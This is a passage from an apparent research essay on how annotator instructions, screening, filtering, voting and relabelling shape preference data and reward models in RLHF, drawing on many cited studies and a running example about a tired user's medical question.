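Designers could get a different result from the same annotators by changing which labels they keep. They might remove the 40% as poor annotators, for example for failing a test whose gold labels came from someone who thinks "helpful" means informative. They might also keep only the majority's verdict on each pair, or only pairs with at least 70% agreement.

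| What the designers keep | A over B | A over C | B over C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every label | 60% | 60% | 100% | B |
| The majority's verdict on each pair | 100% | 100% | 100% | A |
| Labels from the 60% only | 100% | 100% | 100% | A |
| Pairs with at least 70% agreement | removed | removed | 100% | B is above C, but nothing places A |

In the last case, the reward model will still give A a score, but it will have to extrapolate from other prompts or from whatever A has in common with B and C. If annotators tended to prefer long answers elsewhere, A might score well just for being long.

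The second and third rows have the same percentages. Someone who received only the filtered data couldn't tell whether the designers had taken majority votes, removed two-fifths of their annotators, or hired people who all agreed.

### Different reasons, identical labels

Pukdee and colleagues describe the information in unfiltered comparisons as the probability that one answer is preferred to another, for each pair and prompt, whatever process produced the choices. These probabilities are sometimes enough to work out people's full rankings. If every annotator has a fixed order of preference, the three percentages in the first row can only come from the two groups described above. Everyone prefers B to C, which leaves three possible orders, and the other two percentages determine how common each one is.

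The comparisons don't show why 40% of annotators put A last. These annotators may have read "helpful" as "responsible", or read it the same way as everyone else but believe that software shouldn't discuss blood tests with worried people. They may have opened a page of longer instructions that the others skipped, or they may just dislike long answers. Relaxed annotators can produce the same labels as cautious ones if their instructions ask for more caution. The labels record the combined effect of the instructions, how annotators read them, and the annotators' values, so we can't identify the cause from the labels.

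Often it isn't even clear that there are two groups. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) studies what designers can infer about a single pair of answers when labels are anonymous and annotators have to pick one. It distinguishes lasting differences between people from choices that vary each time a person is asked, and from having no preference. The table applies the paper's model to four situations in which 60% of labels favour A over B. It assumes that people with no preference choose at random, and that nobody remembers their first choice when asked again.

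| What is really happening | Two annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, gives different answers | Would say "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups read "helpful" differently | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Two groups read it the same way but have different values | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone leans towards A but wavers | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 20% prefer A and 80% have no preference | 48% | 40% | 80% |

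An ordinary dataset gives designers at most the first column of figures. Saravanan and colleagues proved that no test based only on such data can reliably distinguish these situations better than chance. Designers can ask the same person twice to see how much of the disagreement lasts, and let annotators report no preference to see how many would otherwise have to invent one. They need both methods to measure everything in the model.

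How designers should handle a split in the labels depends on its cause. If annotators waver between the two responses, designers should collect more labels. If 80% of annotators don't care which response is chosen, the pair may not be worth training on. If groups of annotators read the instruction differently, designers should rewrite it. If the groups have different values, someone has to decide whose values count, or whether different users should get different answers.

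Instability is a problem in existing data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who had rated the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the exchange, the user said "Hello" and the model greeted them and offered to help.

Repeated questions wouldn't separate the first two rows of the table, though. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" could mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. An annotator who always applies the same reading passes every consistency check. To find such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether a question works the same way for different groups.

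Comparisons also hide how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose half of annotators value answer B 3 points above answer A, and the other half value it 1 point below. On average, B is better by 1 point. If the first half instead valued B 1 point above A and the other half valued it 3 points below, A would be better by 1 point on average. The annotators' choices split evenly in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues used this example to prove that no algorithm can always recover the average value of answers from such comparisons, no matter how many it has.

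### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean and a spread, and the chance that one answer beats another depends on how much their ranges overlap.

In the tired-user example, the model can match all three percentages almost exactly by putting B just above C, both with hardly any spread, and giving A a slightly higher mean and a very wide spread. That spread shows designers that A divides people, which a single score would have hidden. Ranking answers by the mean puts A first. Designers who want to avoid answers that some people strongly object to can instead rank by the low end of each range, which puts B first and A last.

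However, the method doesn't explain the division, because A would have the same wide spread if every annotator changed their mind about it from day to day.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The researchers could largely tell from the prompts which aim annotators had used, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite aim. They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

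An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 25% of jailbreaks. Ranking answers by the low end of their predicted range of scores cut this to 20% for one distributional model and 13% for another. These models predicted which answer annotators found more helpful about 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. But when the researchers ranked by the mean, both distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary one, at 31% and 32%, so the improvement came from ranking by the low end. The test also favoured the distributional method, because the researchers knew that the data mixed two aims and had made the mixture harder to detect from the prompts.

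With distributional learning, annotators can work as before, but designers must keep conflicting labels. If designers pass on only majority verdicts, the model cannot learn that A is divisive.

### Recording who chose, and offering a third option

If each label comes with a code identifying the annotator, designers can see that the people who choose B over A also choose C over A. They can then decide how much each group should count instead of leaving the weighting to accident, though the codes don't determine which response should win. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, under its model, weighting labels by individual lets designers reach any weighted average of annotators' preferences. In the example, A comes first if the informative group gets more than two-thirds of the weight, and B comes first if it gets less.

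Shirali and colleagues show that just knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person allows an approximate correction for disagreement. They also give an exact method, which needs every type of annotator to label every pair. It trains the policy directly, as DPO does, and learns only from the pairs on which all types agree. In the example, that leaves only B against C, as the 70% filter did. The method assumes that annotators are inconsistent enough to agree by chance sometimes, but the two groups here never agree about A. They suggest that it may be more practical to train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores.

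Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that the number of varied comparisons needed to work out one person's preferences grows with the number of features the reward model uses, and realistic models use very many. With only one comparison per person, the task can be impossible. If half of annotators have one set of tastes and the other half have exactly the opposite, every pair splits 50 to 50, so their labels can't be distinguished from those of a group split evenly between any other two opposite sets of tastes.

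Their solution is to have each person choose the best of three answers. This can recover the mix of tastes in the population, even with one choice per person, but only if the answers vary enough, what people see doesn't depend on their tastes, and each person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of its features. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different model. They found that best-of-three choices, unlike choices between pairs, can show whether people who like one answer also tend to like another.

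Asking annotators to choose among A, B and C would quickly expose the problem in the tired-user example. 60% would pick A, 40% would pick B and nobody would pick C, but the reward model's scores predict 38%, 51% and 11%. OpenAI already had this kind of data in its InstructGPT rankings, but it split the rankings into pairs for training.

The practical gains from three-way choices are less certain. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated annotators with opposite personalities and trained models to predict their choices. Accuracy for the two personalities was 52% and 55% with pairs, and 58% for both with best-of-three data. Models given each annotator's personality reached 76% and 77%, so three-way choices made up only a small part of the difference.

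Many developers could cheaply add annotator identity codes and repeated questions, at least for a sample of their data. Ghafouri and colleagues had to choose their datasets carefully because the same person rarely rates the same output twice in the more widely used ones.

### Stating the context of each judgement

A more direct solution is to write down the standard used for each judgement. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), Pitis, Xiao and colleagues proposed splitting preference modelling into two steps. The first is to choose a context, such as a criterion or a description of the user. The second is to judge which answer is better in that context.

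They showed that the total error is at most the error in judging the answers when the context is right plus the effect of choosing the wrong context. If a model judges answers well when given the right context, most of the remaining difficulty lies in finding out what the user wants.

To test whether models can do the second step, Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to generate more than 20,000 examples in which the better answer depends entirely on the context. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer is better if the essay should include facts about nutrition and history, the other if it should cover the effect on the food industry. Without the context, an existing reward model chose correctly 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the context, it reached 87%, and a version trained on such examples reached 98.5%. They acknowledge that they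 made the examples fairly easy to judge once the context is known. Real annotation instructions are often less clear than these contexts.

For the tired user, designers could replace "more helpful" with two separate questions, asking which answer better explains the possible causes and which is safer to follow without seeing a doctor. If the annotators disagreed only because they read "helpful" differently, nearly all of them should now choose A for the first question and B for the second. The designers would then know that they still had to decide which question matters more for this user.

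If the disagreement was about values, it would reappear when annotators were asked which answer the chatbot *should* give. The 40% could agree that A explains more and still think the chatbot shouldn't send it. Stating a context can therefore distinguish between the cases in the first two rows of the earlier table, which repeated questions and a "no preference" button can't do, but only if designers change the wording and compare the choices people make under each version.

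Most preference datasets don't record a context for each label. Project Lily's contractors write summaries of user intent, which come closer to providing that context but don't record how each contractor interprets the instructions.

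## Experiments that change what annotators are asked, taught or told

Suppose a developer tells half its annotators to "choose the more helpful answer" and gives the other half a page on when a chatbot should recommend a doctor. If the developer assigns the instructions at random and everyone judges the same answers, any difference between the two halves that is too large to be chance comes from the instructions. Ordinary preference datasets don't allow this comparison, but researchers have made it in experiments, mostly with tasks simpler than judging a chatbot.

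### Personal opinion or a common standard

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) asked 60 people in the UK to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They randomly divided the annotators into three groups of 20 and gave each group different instructions.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
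| Opinion | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Ignore what other people might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Definition | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Guidelines | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed criteria, and a request to ignore personal feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 |

If the annotators had split the same way on every post, about 3 of the 20 in the opinion group would have disagreed with the majority on each one, and fewer than 1 in the guidelines group. Kappa is very low in the opinion and definition groups partly because most labels fell into one category, so annotators would have agreed about two-thirds of the time by chance.

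Annotators who were asked about "criteria" and given a one-sentence definition agreed with each other no more than annotators who were asked for their opinions. There was also no systematic difference between the two groups in which posts their members disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little guidance tend to fall back on their own views. The instruction "choose the more helpful answer" may have the same problem, since it is shorter than the definition and doesn't define anything.

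The detailed criteria may not explain the whole improvement, because the guidelines group was also asked to ignore personal feelings and the definition group wasn't. The criteria probably explain most of it, since a request to be objective doesn't help anyone decide a borderline case.

The researchers picked only posts on which one of three earlier annotators had disagreed with the other two, so the guidelines had more disagreement to remove than they would in an ordinary sample. Hate speech is also easier to write rules for than helpfulness. Even with detailed instructions, InstructGPT's annotators agreed only about 73% of the time, roughly the rate in this study's opinion group. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that long guidelines won't bring annotators of chatbot answers close to 94% agreement.

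### One answer at a time, or two

Instructions also determine the form of annotators' judgements. Developers usually ask annotators to choose between two answers because they expect this to be more reliable than scoring each one. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, each with two chatbot answers. Thirty-three graduate students judged the answers, with two students assigned to each prompt.

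Every student worked in both formats at different times. In one, they rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers and chose the better one or neither. The researchers asked them to judge "quality" but deliberately didn't define it.

Pairwise choices were no more reliable than separate ratings. Two students made the same choice on 59% of pairs, compared with 54% when the researchers worked out the choices from the separate ratings. But they also made opposite choices more often, on 19% of pairs compared with 14%. Kappa was almost the same, at 0.40 for pairwise choices and 0.38 for separate ratings.

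The format did seem to affect what individual students chose. The same student's choices matched across the two formats only 60% of the time. In 12% of cases, the student's preference reversed, and in the remaining 28%, one format produced a preference and the other a tie. For example, a student might give both of the tired user's answers 4 out of 5, and only notice how little B explains when it appears next to A.

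However, nobody judged the same answers twice in the same format, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency over time, and the experiment can't show how many.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also found strong disagreement on about 10% of separate ratings and 13% of pairs, but the two sets of items overlapped by only about a quarter. They conclude that difficulty depends more on the task's design than on the items. With only two students per item, though, one careless answer could make an item look contentious, which would reduce the overlap even if the format made no difference.

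### Knowing that the choice will train an AI

Annotators generally know that their choices will train a model, and this may change what they choose. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game. In each round, a partner proposed how to split $10. If the participant accepted, both received their shares. Otherwise, neither received anything. Accepting always pays more, but people often refuse low offers because they seem unfair.

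Participants played 24 rounds, half with partners described as human and half with partners described as AI. Offers ranged from $1 to $6. The researchers paid each participant a bonus of 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so refusing an offer of $3 or less cost at most 15 cents.

In the first experiment, the researchers told 110 people that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a later session. Another 103 people played without hearing anything about training. Those who thought they were training an AI refused more of the offers between $1 and $3. The published test statistics imply a modest difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. The two groups showed no clear difference on offers of $4 or more.

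These participants may have been trying to get themselves better offers later. The second experiment therefore added 107 people and told them that only others would face the AI they trained. This group refused low offers more often than the control group by about 0.69 standard deviations, compared with about 0.62 for people who expected to face the AI themselves. The researchers found no significant difference between the two training groups.

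In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) invited participants back and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. People who had previously trained one kept up the behaviour they had adopted while doing so. If annotators form habits in the same way, they could carry one project's standards into the next.

It is less clear that participants were deliberately teaching the AI to be fair. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests that they may have followed a natural tendency to refuse unfair offers, without thinking about the consequences. Later experiments in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) support this. In these experiments, the AI would learn how to respond to proposals that participants or others made in a follow-up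 session. Participants refused low offers, even though someone who wanted to earn as much as possible should have accepted them, because accepting pays immediately and teaches the AI to accept low offers too.

In the 2023 experiments, people in the training groups also saw a picture of a webcam as a reminder. Feeling watched might have made them stricter about fairness, whatever they thought about AI.

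A bargaining game is very different from comparing chatbot answers, because it has a familiar norm of fairness and the player's own money is at stake. A developer's annotators also all know what their work is for, so there is no uninformed group to compare them with. The result that seems most likely to carry over to annotation is that people may choose differently for an AI than for themselves. An annotator who would personally want the list of causes and blood tests might still choose "see a doctor" for a chatbot that will advise millions of people.

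Treiman and colleagues present this as a problem for developers who assume training data reflects people's ordinary preferences. Whether it is a distortion depends on whether designers want to know what annotators would like to receive or how annotators think an AI should behave.

### Two ways to judge a driver

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) measured how instructions affected both people's choices and the reward an algorithm learned from those choices. Participants judged a van moving around a grid.

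The van loses 1 point per move, or 2 on brick. It gains 1 for a coin and loses 1 for a roadblock. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the game. Participants learned these rules and practised driving, then watched pairs of short clips, usually three moves long, and chose between them.

Annotators can reasonably judge a clip by its score so far, which the researchers call partial return, or by how far the driving fell short of the best possible play, which they call regret. Suppose the van starts six moves from its destination. In one clip it drives three moves towards the destination and scores −3. In the other it drives three moves away and collects a coin, scoring −2. The second clip has the better score so far, but it leaves the van nine moves from the destination instead of three, so the van will finish at least 5 points behind.

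The researchers taught everyone in this setting the same scoring rules, whereas in every chatbot dataset nobody knows what annotators really value. If two groups choose differently here, they are probably applying the same values in different ways.

The researchers gave the choices, but not the scoring rules, to an algorithm that estimated how many points each event was worth, assuming that people were using one of the two standards. They then calculated how a van would drive to maximise the estimated points and scored that driving by the true rules. They called the driving near-optimal if its score was more than 90% of the way from random to perfect driving.

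They tried three ways to move people towards a chosen standard:

- **Showing the figures.** Participants saw each clip's score so far, or its shortfall from the best play, but nobody told them to use it. This is only possible when the researchers already know the true reward, so the experiment tests whether people can be influenced at all.
- **Teaching the standard.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised on examples with feedback, and then judged new clips without help. The question also changed to match, for example to "which path has the highest score so far?"
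- **Rewording the question.** The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Other participants answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The researchers repeated the teaching experiment with a new game and the rewording experiment with an element of chance. The percentages in the table are the share of choices that fit the target standard, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

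| What changed | Target standard | People per group | Choices that fit | Learned reward, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures shown | Score so far | 39 (control 42) | 48.6% → 75.3% | Better |
| Figures shown | Best play | 43 (control 42) | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better |
| Standard taught | Score so far | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Worse |
| Standard taught | Best play | 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Better |
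| Standard taught, then a new game | Score so far | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Better |
| Standard taught, then a new game | Best play | 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | Better |
| Question reworded | Score so far | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Better |
| Question reworded | Best play | 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better |
| Question reworded, with chance | Expected result | 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | Better |
| Question reworded, with chance | Best play | 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | Mixed |

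Showing the figures and teaching the standard both worked well in the original game. The teaching results also suggest that people can apply a standard even when their own views only partly agree with it, at least in a game like this one. After the task, the researchers asked participants how often they agreed with the standard they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Those taught to judge by the score so far averaged 4.2, and those taught to judge by the best play averaged 6.3, yet both groups followed their standard in about 75% of choices.

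### Where the driving experiments failed

Teaching people to judge by the score so far made their choices fit the assumed standard much better, but the learned reward got worse. This seems to be because the clips being compared were the same length. Suppose the algorithm adds 2 points to the value of every move. Two three-move clips each gain 6 points, so the comparison between them doesn't change. The algorithm therefore can't learn from such clips whether a move loses a point or earns one. If it wrongly learns that every move earns a point, a van can get the highest score by moving forever and never arriving.

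Clips of different lengths can settle the question, for example when the van reaches its destination early in one. Only 72 of the 500 pairs included a clip that ended early. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial labels for pairs in which one van reached its destination early, the learned rewards improved. They nevertheless conclude that all the teaching interventions produced better rewards, which their results contradict.

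Chatbot designers could run into a similar problem. Annotators might follow an instruction about medical caution perfectly, but if both answers in every pair were cautious, designers would learn little from their choices about how much caution the annotators wanted.

The teaching had mixed results when participants moved to a new game. After learning a standard in the driving game, they learned the rules of a game about a spaceship trying to reach Earth and judged clips from it. Those taught to judge by the score so far applied that standard in the new game, but those taught to judge by the best play did no better than the control group. The best-play group reported more trouble concentrating and less confidence in their calculations, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. They also point out that the control group's choices already fitted this standard 73% of the time, which left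 less room for improvement.

The reward learned from the best-play group's choices improved, even though the choices fitted the standard no better than before. The same happened when the researchers reworded the question to favour the best play. Perhaps the choices changed in a useful way that the percentages don't measure. The improvement could also be due to chance, because the groups had only nine or ten people and the researchers judged the learned rewards by inspecting graphs.

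The version with chance added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. A sensible gamble could now end badly, so the quality of a decision no longer always matched the quality of its result. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to make people consider where the van ended up. Neither this question nor the one about decision-making moved choices significantly towards its intended standard. But the question about which path to start with did move them significantly towards judging the quality of the decision. People seem to have interpreted this carefully worded question differently from how the researchers intended.

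Two features of the experiments make the smaller effects hard to trust. The statistical tests treat every choice as a separate observation, but each person made about 50 choices, so one or two unusual people could sway a group of ten. The researchers also replaced people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. In the original teaching experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from each of two groups, the control group and the group learning to judge by the score so far, but only 1 of 11 from the group learning to judge by the best play. The remaining members of the three groups may therefore have differed in more than what they had learned.

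The biggest limitation for chatbots is that in most preference training, annotators judge one answer at a time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that their standards largely coincide in that case, and they expect the approach to be more useful for longer tasks. In a long conversation with the tired user, an annotator could judge how helpful the chatbot has been so far, or whether it has put the user on the way to a diagnosis. But no scoring rule sets the value of a diagnosis in points, so designers couldn't teach annotators to calculate the answer. Rewording the question would be the easiest method to transfer, but it had the weakest effect on people's choices.

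### Copying the examples

Annotators sometimes write training material as well as judge it, as some did for InstructGPT. Instructions for this kind of work often include examples.

In *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022), Parmar, Mishra and colleagues studied 14 datasets for testing language understanding, most made up of questions annotators had written. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared a simple wording pattern, and about 61% of the finished dataset followed the same pattern. One set of instructions for questions about the duration of events gave three examples that all began with "how long", and 88% of the questions in that part of the dataset began the same way.

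The task itself could explain this, since "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which ten graduate students wrote questions from instructions with and without examples. With examples, 68% of the duration questions used "how long", compared with 38% without. In a task about working out whom a passage refers to, 32% of questions asked "What is the name" with examples, compared with 8% without. Ten students is a very small sample, but the differences are large and match the pattern in the datasets.

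The copying also affected models. DROP, a dataset that tests reasoning with numbers, has many questions that ask how many yards, points or field goals there were. Parmar and colleagues trained a model only on questions that followed this pattern. It scored 75.7 out of 100 on similar test questions and 31.8 on the rest. A model trained on all the questions scored 76.0 and 78.9, so the first model's low score came from its narrower training, not from harder questions.

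Larger models were less affected. On the six datasets that the researchers tested with both sizes of another model, training only on the common pattern left a gap of about 9 points for the smaller size and 4 for the larger. Even the larger one had 770 million parameters, which is very small by today's standards, so a current model might be much less affected.

This is more direct evidence about language models than a driving game, but it comes in two separate parts. The results from the students show that examples affect what people write, and the results from the models show that a narrow set of questions limits what a model learns. Parmar and colleagues didn't train models on data from people who had received different instructions, and their annotators didn't compare answers. The results apply most directly to the answers and conversations that annotators write. They only suggest that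 Anthropic's marked examples about cats and dogs might have influenced which answers annotators chose.

Adding more examples doesn't reliably solve the problem. In five of the datasets, whose instructions had a relatively large number of examples, the pattern was even more common in the annotators' work than in the instructions. Parmar and colleagues suggest giving each annotator a different random selection of examples from a varied and growing pool, which designers could do without changing the rules.

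### From different choices to a different chatbot

None of these experiments randomly assigns annotators different instructions for comparing chatbot answers and then trains a chatbot on each group's choices. The change in choices alone doesn't show how much a chatbot's behaviour would change, because the same change in choices can have a large effect or almost none.

Suppose new instructions raise the share of annotators who choose answer A for the tired user by ten percentage points. Assume that the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, and that β, the strength of the pull towards the starting model, is 0.1. The formulas for ideal training then give these results:

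| Annotators choosing A | How often the trained model writes A |
|---|---|
| 45% → 55% | 12% → 88% |
| 70% → 80% | More than 99.9% in both cases |

In a simplified picture of training, a slight change in the wording of the instructions could reverse the chatbot's usual answer if annotators are closely divided, but if most of them already agree, even an instruction that changes some annotators' choices may have no visible effect.

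To find out whether the page about doctors changes the chatbot, a developer would have to train one model on the choices of annotators who read it and another on the choices of those who didn't, with the same prompts, answers, starting model and β. Training several of each would be better still, because two models can turn out differently even when they learn from identical labels.

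## How screening and filtering change the data

Even when the instructions stay the same, designers can change what a model learns by choosing which annotators to hire and which labels to keep. Each kind of filter depends on an assumption about why annotators disagree.

| Filter | Assumption about disagreement |
|---|---|
| Hiring test | The candidate has poor judgement |
| Gold labels | The annotator made a mistake |
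| Removal of annotators | The annotator is unreliable |
| Dropping disputed pairs | The pair has nothing to teach |
| Majority vote | One answer is better, and most people can see which |
| Rewriting answers | The answers are at fault, and an editor can fix them |
| Relabelling by a model | People made mistakes that a model can correct |

### Choosing and checking annotators

For InstructGPT, OpenAI compared how candidates and its own researchers flagged sensitive text (toxic, sexual or political, for example) and ranked answers by quality. The researchers also gave candidates' replies to delicate prompts a score out of 7. They asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech for, because OpenAI wanted a varied team but couldn't legally hire by demographics. The cutoffs were about 75% for agreement and 6 out of 7 for the replies, though OpenAI applied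 them loosely and made the final choice by judgement.

An agreement threshold can't distinguish a careless candidate from a careful one who reads the instruction differently than the researchers do. Suppose a test has 100 comparisons, and on 30 of them the more informative answer isn't the more cautious one. The researchers take "helpful" to mean informative. A candidate who reads it the same way but errs on a fifth of the questions scores 80%, while one who takes it to mean cautious and makes no errors scores 70%. Any passing threshold between those scores would admit the careless candidate and reject the careful one.

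The tests don't seem to have made OpenAI's annotators unusually likely to agree with each other. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without testing them, to see whether people who hadn't produced the training data would like the model. This untested group had an agreement rate of 77.3%, compared with 72.6% for the tested annotators. The tests may still have worked well for their main purpose, which was to find people who notice sensitive content.

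Designers use gold labels to keep testing annotators after the hiring test. They mix pairs they have already judged into an annotator's work and check whether the annotator's choices match their own. If one answer in each pair is obviously broken, this catches people who aren't reading, but debatable pairs also catch people who interpret the instruction differently.

Designers can retrain annotators who fail quality checks, discard their labels or dismiss the annotators. Anthropic did little of this for HH-RLHF. Bai and colleagues banned a few crowdworkers for very poor work but otherwise relied on spot-checks of crowdworkers' writing, guessing that good writers would also be good judges of answers. They didn't filter anyone by agreement rate. A later check of about 320 comparisons found about 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, which Bai and colleagues called poor compared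 with similar projects.

But the same check gives their approach some support. Anthropic's largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers themselves did. A plausible reason is that individual slips tend to cancel out when a model learns from many people, although a habit that most crowdworkers shared, such as favouring answers with links, would not. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was poor, because the reward model's accuracy was several percentage points lower on it than on the full test set.

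### Dropping pairs and counting votes

Anthropic discarded comparisons that annotators marked with the weakest preference, which removes close calls. Requiring annotators to agree removes disputed pairs, even when the preferences are strong. If one annotator strongly prefers A for the tired user and another strongly prefers B, Anthropic's rule keeps both labels, but an agreement rule discards the pair. Anthropic couldn't have required agreement for most of its data, because normally only the person holding the conversation chose between the answers.

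Discarding close calls also has a drawback. When people find two answers equally good, their labels train the reward model to give both similar scores. Without such pairs, training does less to keep those scores close. OpenAI encouraged its annotators to mark ties.

Disputed pairs can make up a substantial part of a dataset. For *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a test set for reward models that judge text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three computer science PhD students wrote criteria for comparing pairs of answers, and all three then labelled each pair by those criteria. The researchers discarded 23% of the samples because the criteria were invalid, and then 15% because the labels conflicted, which left 3,725. Together, the two cuts removed 38% of the samples, or about 35% if the 15% refers to what remained after the first cut.

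Only the 15% involves disagreement, but that is a lot for three people from the same field applying a written criterion rather than a vague word like "helpful". Removing these pairs makes sense for a test set, because a test needs correct answers. But a reward model can then do well on the test while being far too confident about answers that divide people.

Designers who want to keep disputed pairs can label them by majority vote. Coyne notes that Condorcet-style reasoning can justify this for questions of fact. If each annotator judges independently and has a 70% chance of being right, the majority of five will be right about 84% of the time.

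A vote by a few people is a much less reliable guide to preferences. If 60% of the public prefers A, a majority of five randomly chosen annotators will prefer B 32% of the time.

Majority rule can also be a fair way to settle a dispute, even if it doesn't find the truth. Coyne points out that people have more reason to accept losing a vote if they have other chances to be in the majority. Annotators with a consistent minority view may not have those chances. For example, annotators who want chatbots to be cautious about health could lose the vote on nearly every medical question.

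In *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA used a compromise between voting and averaging for a public dataset. They had at least three annotators score each answer from 0 to 4, added more if the first scores were far apart, and averaged the three scores that were closest together. Suppose five annotators give an answer 4, 4, 3, 0 and 0. The closest three average 3.7, while all five average 2.2. The 3.7 is the better figure if the two zeros came from people who weren't paying attention, but if they came from people who noticed a dangerous dose in the answer, the filter has removed the most important labels.

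### Rewriting and relabelling

When both answers are poor, a choice between them teaches a model little, so designers can ask someone to rewrite one and use the new version as the preferred answer. NVIDIA's later HelpSteer3 data (2025) includes answers that annotators edited in response to written criticism. For the tired user, an editor could add the list of blood tests to answer B, which might satisfy both the annotators who wanted information and those who wanted caution. But unless someone else compares the new answer with A, the data records only the editor's preference.

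Designers can also have a model write or check the labels. For part of their training data, Jin and colleagues took pairs of answers from existing datasets and had GPT-4o write a preference that favoured one answer in each pair, along with the matching label. Three other models then checked that the label fitted the stated preference. This produced about 69,000 pairs.

The checking models' task was fairly well defined because each pair came with its own criterion. If the criterion is only "more helpful", a checking model has to interpret "helpful" itself, and it may reject a person's label just because that person interpreted the word differently.

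*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, used language models to curate data on a much larger scale. People verified a relatively small set of pairs, which guided the models in curating a collection of 40 million. About 26 million of those went into training. The verified pairs work like gold labels, so the verifiers' idea of which response is better spreads to millions of pairs that no person has checked.

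### Annotators who disagree with themselves

All of these filters compare annotators with other people or with a model. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that designers should first check whether each annotator's own answers are consistent, because a label may not express a preference at all. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers.

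Responses are sorted into four types. The examples come from PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and scored the chatbots' answers out of 100. In each example, one person gave two different scores to the same answer.

| Type of response | What is happening | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | A correct answer about burying a geocache: 89 and 15 | Drop it or give it less weight |
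| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot, from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way, and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misunderstood the task or didn't read the answer | An answer that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though it may not be settled | An answer agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Train on it, and preserve differences between people |

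To find such cases, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 among 683 pairs. Only 65 of the 136 involved the same answer, and in 44 of those the answer also came from the same model. They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

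The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or writing tasks. They considered the content when deciding whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, which partly explains the difference. They also classified only inconsistent scores, so the results don't show how common non-attitudes are in the data as a whole.

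The paper also reports that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with 136 out of 683 (20%). The 56% figure seems to come from a much larger set of about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts. PRISM participants usually scored several models' answers to their opening prompt, so many of these "inconsistencies" may only mean that people liked one answer more than another.

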